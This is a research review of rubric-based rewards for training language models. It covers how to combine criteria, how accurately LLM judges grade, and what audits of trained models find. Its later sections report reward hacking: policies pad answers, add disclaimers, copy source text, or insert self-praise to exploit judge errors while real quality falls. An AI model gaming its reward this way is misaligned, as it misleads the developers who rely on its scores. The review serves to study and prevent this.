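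Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Some developers score each criterion by the judge's confidence instead of a yes/no verdict, using the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the average scores of answers that met a criterion and answers that did not. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion on which the judge is very confident can therefore count several times as much as one on which it is less confident.

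Replacing confidence scores with yes/no verdicts made the rankings worse. On one dataset, confidence scores put 75% of the sets of answers in exactly the right order, while verdicts did so for only 31%, largely because verdicts produce many ties and a tie between unequal answers counts as an error. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same influence lowered the 75% to 70%, partly because it magnified noise on criteria where the scores differed little. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores within each rollout group. Of the methods they compared, this ranked answers best and, when used for training, gave the best result on WritingBench. They define the correct order by the number of criteria met, so the method doesn't account for some criteria mattering more than others.

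Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking into account how hard each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Here the criteria are the questions and each rollout is a student. The probability that a rollout of quality z meets criterion j is

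P_j = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

where b_j is the criterion's difficulty, a_j is how sharply it separates good answers from bad, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the prompt and the criterion's text, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains the rollout's verdicts, given a prior centred on average quality.

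Two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards under this rule, so fewer rollouts tie. On Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of criteria met across four datasets was 1.7 percentage points higher than with GRPO on a weighted sum. But the differences on two other models were −0.2 and +0.1, and Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once. The method's practical advantages may be more reliable. Median answers were shorter for every model and dataset, and the method can skip criteria that aren't worth judging. With about half the usual calls to the judge, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 percentage points of its result with the weighted sum and full judging.

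The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which fits the ambulance example poorly. If the four criteria separated good answers from bad equally well, B would probably get a higher estimate than A, because B meets three criteria and A meets one. Item response theory measures how informative a criterion is, but an omission can be fatal even if it isn't informative about the rest of the answer.

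### Which rule suits which task

The weighted sum did not do harm everywhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and graded their answers on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and including only material that helps. The table shows the change from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

| Field | Weighted sum | Rewritten bundles |
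|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under the plain sum, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of decided pairs. It is unclear why, since the writing rubrics also gave substantial credit for correct material that nobody had requested. The trained model may have worked the additions into the text instead of putting them at the end. A weighted sum also suits tasks where the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, where an answer should cover as much of the scientific literature as possible, the plain sum scored 62.9 and rewritten bundles scored 61.1.

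In science, bundling the criteria without rewriting them, or scoring them holistically, recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while rewriting them as bundles recovered 7.5. The science rubrics were short and often required actual derivations, so answers had never earned credit for just naming the right items. The answers lost focus because the model added correct but unnecessary material, and changing only the formula for combining the criteria did little to prevent this.

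All-or-nothing scoring is most attractive when an incomplete answer has little value, the criteria are few and easy to check, and the policy already meets all of them occasionally. Tasks with detailed instructions often meet these conditions. If the policy almost never produces a complete answer, it needs partial credit to start learning, though the developer should check whether it stops improving after learning the easier criteria.

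In medical advice and similar tasks, some omissions matter far more than others, but the rubric is too long for most answers to satisfy in full. Holistic scoring is a sensible first choice for these tasks, because in medicine it matched the rewritten bundles without requiring the rubric to be restructured. A veto is worth adding for an omission that makes the whole answer unacceptable, if the judge can detect that omission reliably. Where the judge is less reliable, Lv and colleagues' results support reducing the credit for dependent criteria rather than removing it.

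## How accurately judges grade against a rubric

Vetoes, bundles and all-or-nothing scoring depend on how often the judge grades a single criterion correctly. Researchers measure this by having a judge and human experts grade the same fixed set of answers, before any model has trained on the judge's scores. In most of these tests, a strong judge agrees with the experts on roughly four verdicts in five. How good that is depends on how often experts agree with one another, which varies widely between fields.

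### Agreement with experts

A simple percentage can flatter a judge. When physicians graded answers for HealthBench, they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of cases. Many studies therefore report macro-F1, which starts from a separate score for each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × (times the judge and the experts both gave the verdict) / (times the judge gave it + times the experts gave it)

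Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The judge that always answers "met" would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for the other verdict, so its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

GPT-4.1's 0.709 on HealthBench is well above that, and there may not be much room for improvement, because physicians often disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, and little of this disagreement came from unusually harsh or lenient individuals. The odds of a split more than doubled when the conversation left out necessary context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

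Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most disputed, and physicians disagreed on them in 25.8% of cases. A veto based on such a criterion could give 0 to an answer that a second physician would have passed. The comparison covers only 34 general criteria, not the thousands written for individual conversations, so it is indirect evidence about the rubrics that developers usually train on.

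In some fields, experts agree with each other much more than judges agree with them. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote criteria for long reports and graded the reports of three models. When other experts regraded 1,127 of the verdicts, their agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.792, and GPT-4.1 had 0.763. If met and unmet criteria were equally common, these figures would mean that experts agreed with each other about 96% of the time and with the best judge about 79%. Disagreement among experts can't explain a gap that large. Gemini-2.5-Pro did much better in physics (0.873) than in chemistry (0.702), so a judge's average over fields doesn't reliably show how accurate it is in any one field.

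OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on an even harder grading task. Agents try to reproduce the results of machine learning papers, and the rubrics break each paper down into criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. For each criterion, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. Measured against human graders, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts.

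Judges agree most with human raters when a criterion leaves little to interpretation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three human raters. On a checkable rubric for task quality, agreement between the judges and the human raters was 88% as high as agreement among the human raters. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) found that judges did worst on the measures its human raters had disagreed on most.

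Agreement between judges and humans varies widely across other 2026 benchmarks. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between its judge and legal experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests whether a chatbot's answer commits a particular violation, reports 0.71 between the judge and human annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. *SecRespond* (2026) reports 0.94 for grading the response to a cyberattack, but it used only one expert and a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

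### Criteria that judges dispute

Averages like these include many verdicts that almost any judge would get right. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed these by having four models grade answers against instruction-following checklists and discarding every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed formed an easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, arbitrated the rest, and the criteria on which the two agreed formed a hard set.

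GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard one. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so random guessing would get 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored near chance on the hard set, at 55.7%, while Gemini-3-Pro reached 83.0% and o3 reached 84.8%. The o3 result is partly circular because o3 was used to help set the official labels. In a check of 160 verdicts from both sets, people agreed with the official label 85% of the time, so a score in the mid-eighties may be about as high as this test can measure.

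These criteria are deliberately atypical, but they may resemble the grading decisions that matter in training. Answers sampled from the same policy often differ in small ways, so a judge could correctly grade everything they have in common and still misgrade the one criterion that separates them.

### How stable the verdicts are

A judge's average results can be very stable across repeated runs. Wang, Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 three times with the same prompt, and its macro-F1 varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But individual verdicts can flip in opposite directions without changing the average, and each verdict affects the reward for a particular rollout.

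A judge's average accuracy can change little even when many of its verdicts change. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash grade students' written answers on chemistry exams, first without examples and then with five graded examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, but 54 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong, together more than a tenth of the 819 verdicts. Some of them might also have changed if the model had graded the answers again with the same prompt. According to the theory of normalization, even a few such changes can determine the advantages in a group of similar answers.

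Changing the judge often affects grades more than changing the prompt does. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from a small model. When each judge read the whole checklist at once and gave verdicts without an explanation, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges graded each criterion in a separate call and explained their reasoning first, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

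Separate calls also made the verdicts more accurate. The table shows balanced accuracy on a sample from both of Pan and colleagues' sets.

| How the judge grades | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

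The benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit of separate calls because of how it selects criteria. It keeps only criteria on which models disagreed when they read the whole checklist, and its easy set contains those on which they agreed when they graded each criterion alone. The result still suggests that holistic scoring, where the judge reads everything in one call, may be less accurate. But holistic scoring did better than the weighted sum in the medical training experiment, so more accurate verdicts on each criterion don't guarantee a better reward.

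Shuffling the possible ratings had no consistent effect in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. Without shuffling, agreement with the reference labels fell by 0.4 points for one judge and 4.3 for another, and rose by 4.6 for a third. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote also gave mixed results. They ran each version only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

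Clarifying a rubric can make judges agree more with each other without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five judges on three human-labeled datasets. A language model clarified the grading instructions without seeing the labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Repeatable scores can also be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. A developer who checks a judge only against itself or other judges could therefore miss an error that they all share.

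### Length, leniency and familiar text

Judges seem to detect missing content more easily than excess. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known faults, and one criterion was whether the answer was too short, too long or about right. Gemini-3-Flash identified 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A brevity criterion may therefore do little to restrain a policy that earns points by adding material, as the medical models did.

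Judges also differ in how leniently they grade. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 scored each of the three models about 5 percentage points higher than the experts did, while one small Nvidia model scored them 27 to 30 points lower. A judge that is equally lenient towards every answer does little harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. A judge does more harm when it is lenient on some criteria or kinds of answer and strict on others.

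Earlier studies found that judges favour their own writing. ProfBench measured this by comparing how much each judge overmarked or undermarked different models' reports. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 overmarked its own reports by 3.8 points, Grok 4's by 2.6 and DeepSeek-R1's by 1.5. But Grok 4 graded DeepSeek-R1's reports slightly more generously than its own, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, undermarked o3's reports by 14.5 points and Grok 4's by only 0.7. With yes/no criteria, judges' bias towards models from their own developer was therefore neither large nor consistent.

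*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work suggesting that a preference for familiar text is a better explanation. This preference distorts rankings of models from different developers. In training, all the rollouts in a group come from one policy, so much of the effect should cancel out, but the policy still has an incentive to write more like the text that is familiar to the judge.

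### AI-written sections against the originals

Writing quality is hard for judges to grade because no single fact settles it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, first published by Meta in September 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from good computer science papers. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of similar length. It was told to match the length because replacements in early tests had been two or three times as long as the original, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

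A judge compared each AI-written replacement section with the original, in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the judge preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. A standard rubric strengthened this preference. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the AI-written version got the higher score every time.

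The rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized human authors for deliberately leaving things out. The medical experiment had the same problem.

Li, Jin and colleagues responded by changing how the rubrics were written. They had a language model repeatedly revise the rubric-writing instructions to raise the scores of human-written sections relative to AI-written ones, telling it to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On five papers held out from this process, the human sections scored 4.2 points below the AI sections with the original instructions and 2.8 points above them with the final ones. The new rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

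Better rubrics did not correct a weak judge's scoring. With the revised rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, stronger judges scored the human text above the AI text, but Qwen3.5-27B still scored the AI text higher.

The human evidence consists of only 38 blind judgments, all made by the researchers themselves. They compared writing from a model trained on the new rubrics with writing from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. None of these judgments compared AI writing with the human original. The researchers assume that the published section is better than the AI version. This is reasonable on average for well-chosen papers, but some of the judges' preferences for the AI version may have been right.

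The blog post *on slop 1* compares a judge's preferences with a human's. In a blind comparison, the author preferred human text to versions rewritten by a model in 90% of cases, while the judge preferred the human text in 5%. One reader's taste is weak evidence, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

### Cost, and the case for checkers

A rubric reward needs an enormous number of verdicts. Suppose a training step uses 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and each rubric has 10 criteria. If the judge grades every criterion separately, one step takes

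64 × 16 × 10 = 10,240 verdicts

The table gives a rough price for this example, based on the 2025 costs of ProfBench's judges, which read about 1,600 to 1,800 tokens per verdict.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on ProfBench | Cost per step | Cost of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.787 | $2 | $1,000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.763 | $32 | $16,000 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.792 | $120 | $60,000 |

The cheapest of these judges is almost as accurate as the most expensive one, partly because Wang, Jung and colleagues chose how much reasoning it used for each type of criterion. Shorter answers cost even less to grade. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for all the grading in a 50-step training run, which took roughly 95,000 verdicts. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt, and each rollout was graded on an average of 7.4 criteria.

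Model judges can be too expensive to supply the reward for long tasks. Grading one attempt on PaperBench with o3-mini cost about $66, so grading the 1,024 rollouts in the example would cost almost $68,000 per step. Human experts can't supply the reward either, because they would need tens of hours to grade each attempt.

Grading the whole checklist at once would cut the example from 10,240 calls to 1,024, with some loss of accuracy. Another way to reduce computation is to read the verdict from a small model's internal activations instead of having the model write it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of a model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict GPT-4o's verdicts on science answers. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 against those verdicts, compared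 with 0.443 for the same model's written verdicts and 0.609 for those of a model with 8 billion parameters.

A checker avoids most of this cost and always returns the same verdict, at least if the program it tests behaves the same way each time. A short program could also check exactly many of the simple criteria that judges grade badly. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was right only 61% of the time about whether items were in the required order and 69% of the time about limits on quantity.

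But a checker's accuracy depends on its rule. An exact-match rule can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and a test suite can accept a faulty program if no test triggers the fault. Repeating the check won't reveal either mistake, because the checker will give the same verdict each time. Developers therefore need to compare a sample of the checker's verdicts with human ones, just as they would for a judge.

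Where good tests do exist, replacing them with a judge can also make training less effective. Li, Jin and colleagues created programming tasks for training and kept those that a weak model mostly failed and a strong model mostly solved. In one version, tests decided whether the models had succeeded. In another, a judge compared their answers with the known solution. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 21.0 on three coding benchmarks before training, 34.0 after training on the tasks selected with tests, and 25.0 after training on those selected with the judge. On one benchmark, training on the judge-selected tasks left the model worse than it was before training. The judge's mistakes thus removed most of the benefit, even though the experiment used the judge only to build the training tasks.

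### From wrong verdicts to worse training

A judge's accuracy is only loosely related to the result of training. Xie and colleagues used two of their judges as rewards for the same policy. The small probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The large gap in the judges' macro-F1, 0.835 against 0.609, led to a fairly small gap in the final score.

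This comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the probe returned a probability for each criterion while the larger judge returned yes or no, so the first policy also received a more finely graded reward. Both accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with scientists. In an audit of a separate set of general prompts, people agreed with about 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts after weighting, and most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity.

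Researchers can separate the effect of accuracy from other differences between judges by adding errors on purpose. When Egashira and colleagues did this, the errors that did lasting damage were those the policy could learn to exploit. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these from random errors.

Suppose a judge grades 98% of a fixed set of answers correctly, and the other 2% are failing answers that it passes, all of which open by claiming to meet every requirement. If the claim raises the reward, the policy will learn to make it in every answer, and the judge will then pass every failing answer. Training has shifted the policy toward the kind of answer that the same judge grades least accurately.

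Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, observed this kind of shift in models that answer questions from supplied documents. Judges often score such answers on faithfulness to the documents. Nagori trained models on quick-to-compute substitutes for the judges' criteria, based on the words that the answer and the documents share. The models learned to copy passages from the documents, which a judge would rate as highly faithful. Counting only answers that the models stated themselves, their accuracy on a set of biomedical questions averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 before training. Models that copied more tended to be less accurate. A formatting penalty, which developers often use to discourage gaming, made the copying worse.

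## What audits of rubric-trained models find

Nagori detected the copying by measuring accuracy, which the reward had left out. Audits of rubric-trained models likewise grade answers by a standard not used in training. The most detailed one is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They found that judges marked criteria as met when they were not, and that worse answers scored higher even when the judge applied the rubric correctly.

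### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. They used RubricHub's rubrics for 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. Throughout training, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers on the same criteria, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from the judge.

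They picked the two judges by comparing several candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers.

| Judge | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly passes: medicine | Wrongly passes: science | Wrongly fails: medicine | Wrongly fails: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
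| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each field add up to 100%, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. They therefore understate how often GPT-4o-mini passes criteria that should fail. By the panel's standard, the untrained model earned only about 30% of the available credit in science, so most criteria should fail. Wrong passes made up 19.8% of all verdicts, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the criteria that should fail.

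The panel makes mistakes too. Measured against about 3,200 human expert verdicts per field, its members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini had 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science. GPT-OSS-120B had 0.80 in both, as good as the panel's members, so the panel may be wrong when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Credit that the panel rejected

To measure hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint, and calculated

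exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medical runs that used the GPT-4o-mini judge to train larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

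Noise probably explains part of these figures. Verdicts that flip from fail to pass are often borderline, so some new credit would be wrong even if the policy had learned nothing. Noise also accounts for a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. But noise alone would not keep the training judge's score rising after the panel's score levelled off, as happened in both fields.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall. The panel's score in medicine rose from 0.246 to 0.379, then slipped to 0.360. HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, shows the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

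Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 verdicts that had earned credit. GPT-5.4 described why each mistake happened, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three types. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, such as one that gave several examples when the criterion asked for at least three, each with an explanation. In 35%, it read something into the answer that was not there, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

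All the judges in this study received the whole rubric in one call. Grading each criterion separately instead changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points, far less than the improvement Pan and colleagues found on disputed criteria.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

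gap = average per token of [log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given the question and the rubric)]

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's own peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked. The gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

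### When the rubric leaves things out

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

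| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions to the graders may have exaggerated the reversal. Graders had to pay special attention to factual errors, score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, and rate conciseness before giving an overall score. On HealthBench prompts, the reversal was much milder. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the cases where both kinds of grading produced a clear winner.

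The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check for errors or require the answer to leave something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

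*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a medical rubric from RubricHub that shows how this can happen. The user asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. The answer fits in one sentence, but the rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that reward using two medical synonyms at least twice each, adding a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and giving a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. One criterion asks for a brief, direct statement of the age range, but a policy can meet it in the first sentence and then add material to meet the others.

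Longer answers also contained more false statements. When the policy's answer to a given prompt met more inclusion criteria, it tended to make more factual claims (correlation 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false did not change with the number of criteria met, so the policy seems to have added claims at its usual error rate in this run. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the cause by training on rubrics with different proportions of the two kinds of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the weighted sum also contributes to failures like this one. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and language models did all the grading except in the check on the panel's accuracy.

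### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so an audit can't easily tell which one a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias, much as Egashira and colleagues did with checkers. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

R = (ordinary judge's score) + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

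The feature was a set of particular words, a blessing addressed to the user, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. A second judge checked only for that feature, so the researchers could track the ordinary score separately. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two (blessings in instruction-following and the fixed format in health answers), the policy never learned to exploit it, probably because its answers almost never had the rewarded feature at the start.

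| Tasks | Planted feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. On both sets of tasks, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. A plausible reason is that training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature that often appears in them spreads early, and the policy then learns to use it to get the bonus. Six runs are little evidence for a general rule, though the pattern held when the researchers changed the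 bonus to 0.3 or 1.

Biases that were discovered later did not do less harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model reached 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, which is well below the untrained model's score. Some of this damage would not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as its judge, several of the hacked models scored about as well as the untrained one.

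Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking without being given the bias they had planted. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down the step where the hacking began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the true start in five of the six runs and off by 82 in the sixth. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking entirely in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

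### Stronger judges and penalties

A stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge. Switching to GPT-OSS-120B lowered the exploitation rate and reduced the loss of overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science policy trained with this judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. Most of the remaining loss presumably comes from flaws in the rubric, which a better judge can't fix.

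Penalties target the omissions directly. In the medical experiment on combining criteria, adding one criterion for relevance and scope raised appropriateness by about 8 points under the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that the policy can earn back the points lost to an ordinary deduction by adding more material. Its failure clauses prevent this within a bundle, because no other content can restore the bundle's credit once a clause applies, but the rubric writer still has to anticipate the fault.

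### Rewriting the rubric

A developer can look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms the fault, and a third repairs the rubric so that the answer loses points. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks until the third model adds a criterion that penalizes the error.

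After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics. When a model criticized its own rubric without writing a bad answer, the resulting rubrics picked the better answer only 71.7% of the time. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons and led every comparison that corrected for length or style. These results are only indirect evidence of less hacking, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the trained policies exploited the judge.

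Other developers revise the rubric while the policy trains, as DR Tulu does. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of answers during training and write new criteria based on the differences. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, the method removes duplicate criteria and adds the rest to a growing pool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better when trained with these rubrics than with fixed, human-written ones, on a test that contained none of the new criteria.

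*RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, isolates the effect of a single rubric revision. During training, all eight rollouts got full credit on more and more of the original criteria. At three checkpoints, the researchers split the run into two branches and trained each for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts each time.

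The timing of rubric revisions may matter as much as their content. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training. Training a new policy on the final rubric from the start did not reproduce the gain, which suggests that the criteria helped because they matched the errors the policy was making at the time. If so, a developer can't avoid the work of revising a rubric by reusing the finished one.

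### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues published in August 2026, ignores a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria when it calculates the reward at each step, without changing the rubric's text. All rollouts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer still scores higher.

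Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger outside judge, score them on prompts from other collections. Without dropout, the outside judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72. In science, the outside judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, and late in training every answer reached the length limit. The table shows the outside judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

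| Model and field | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

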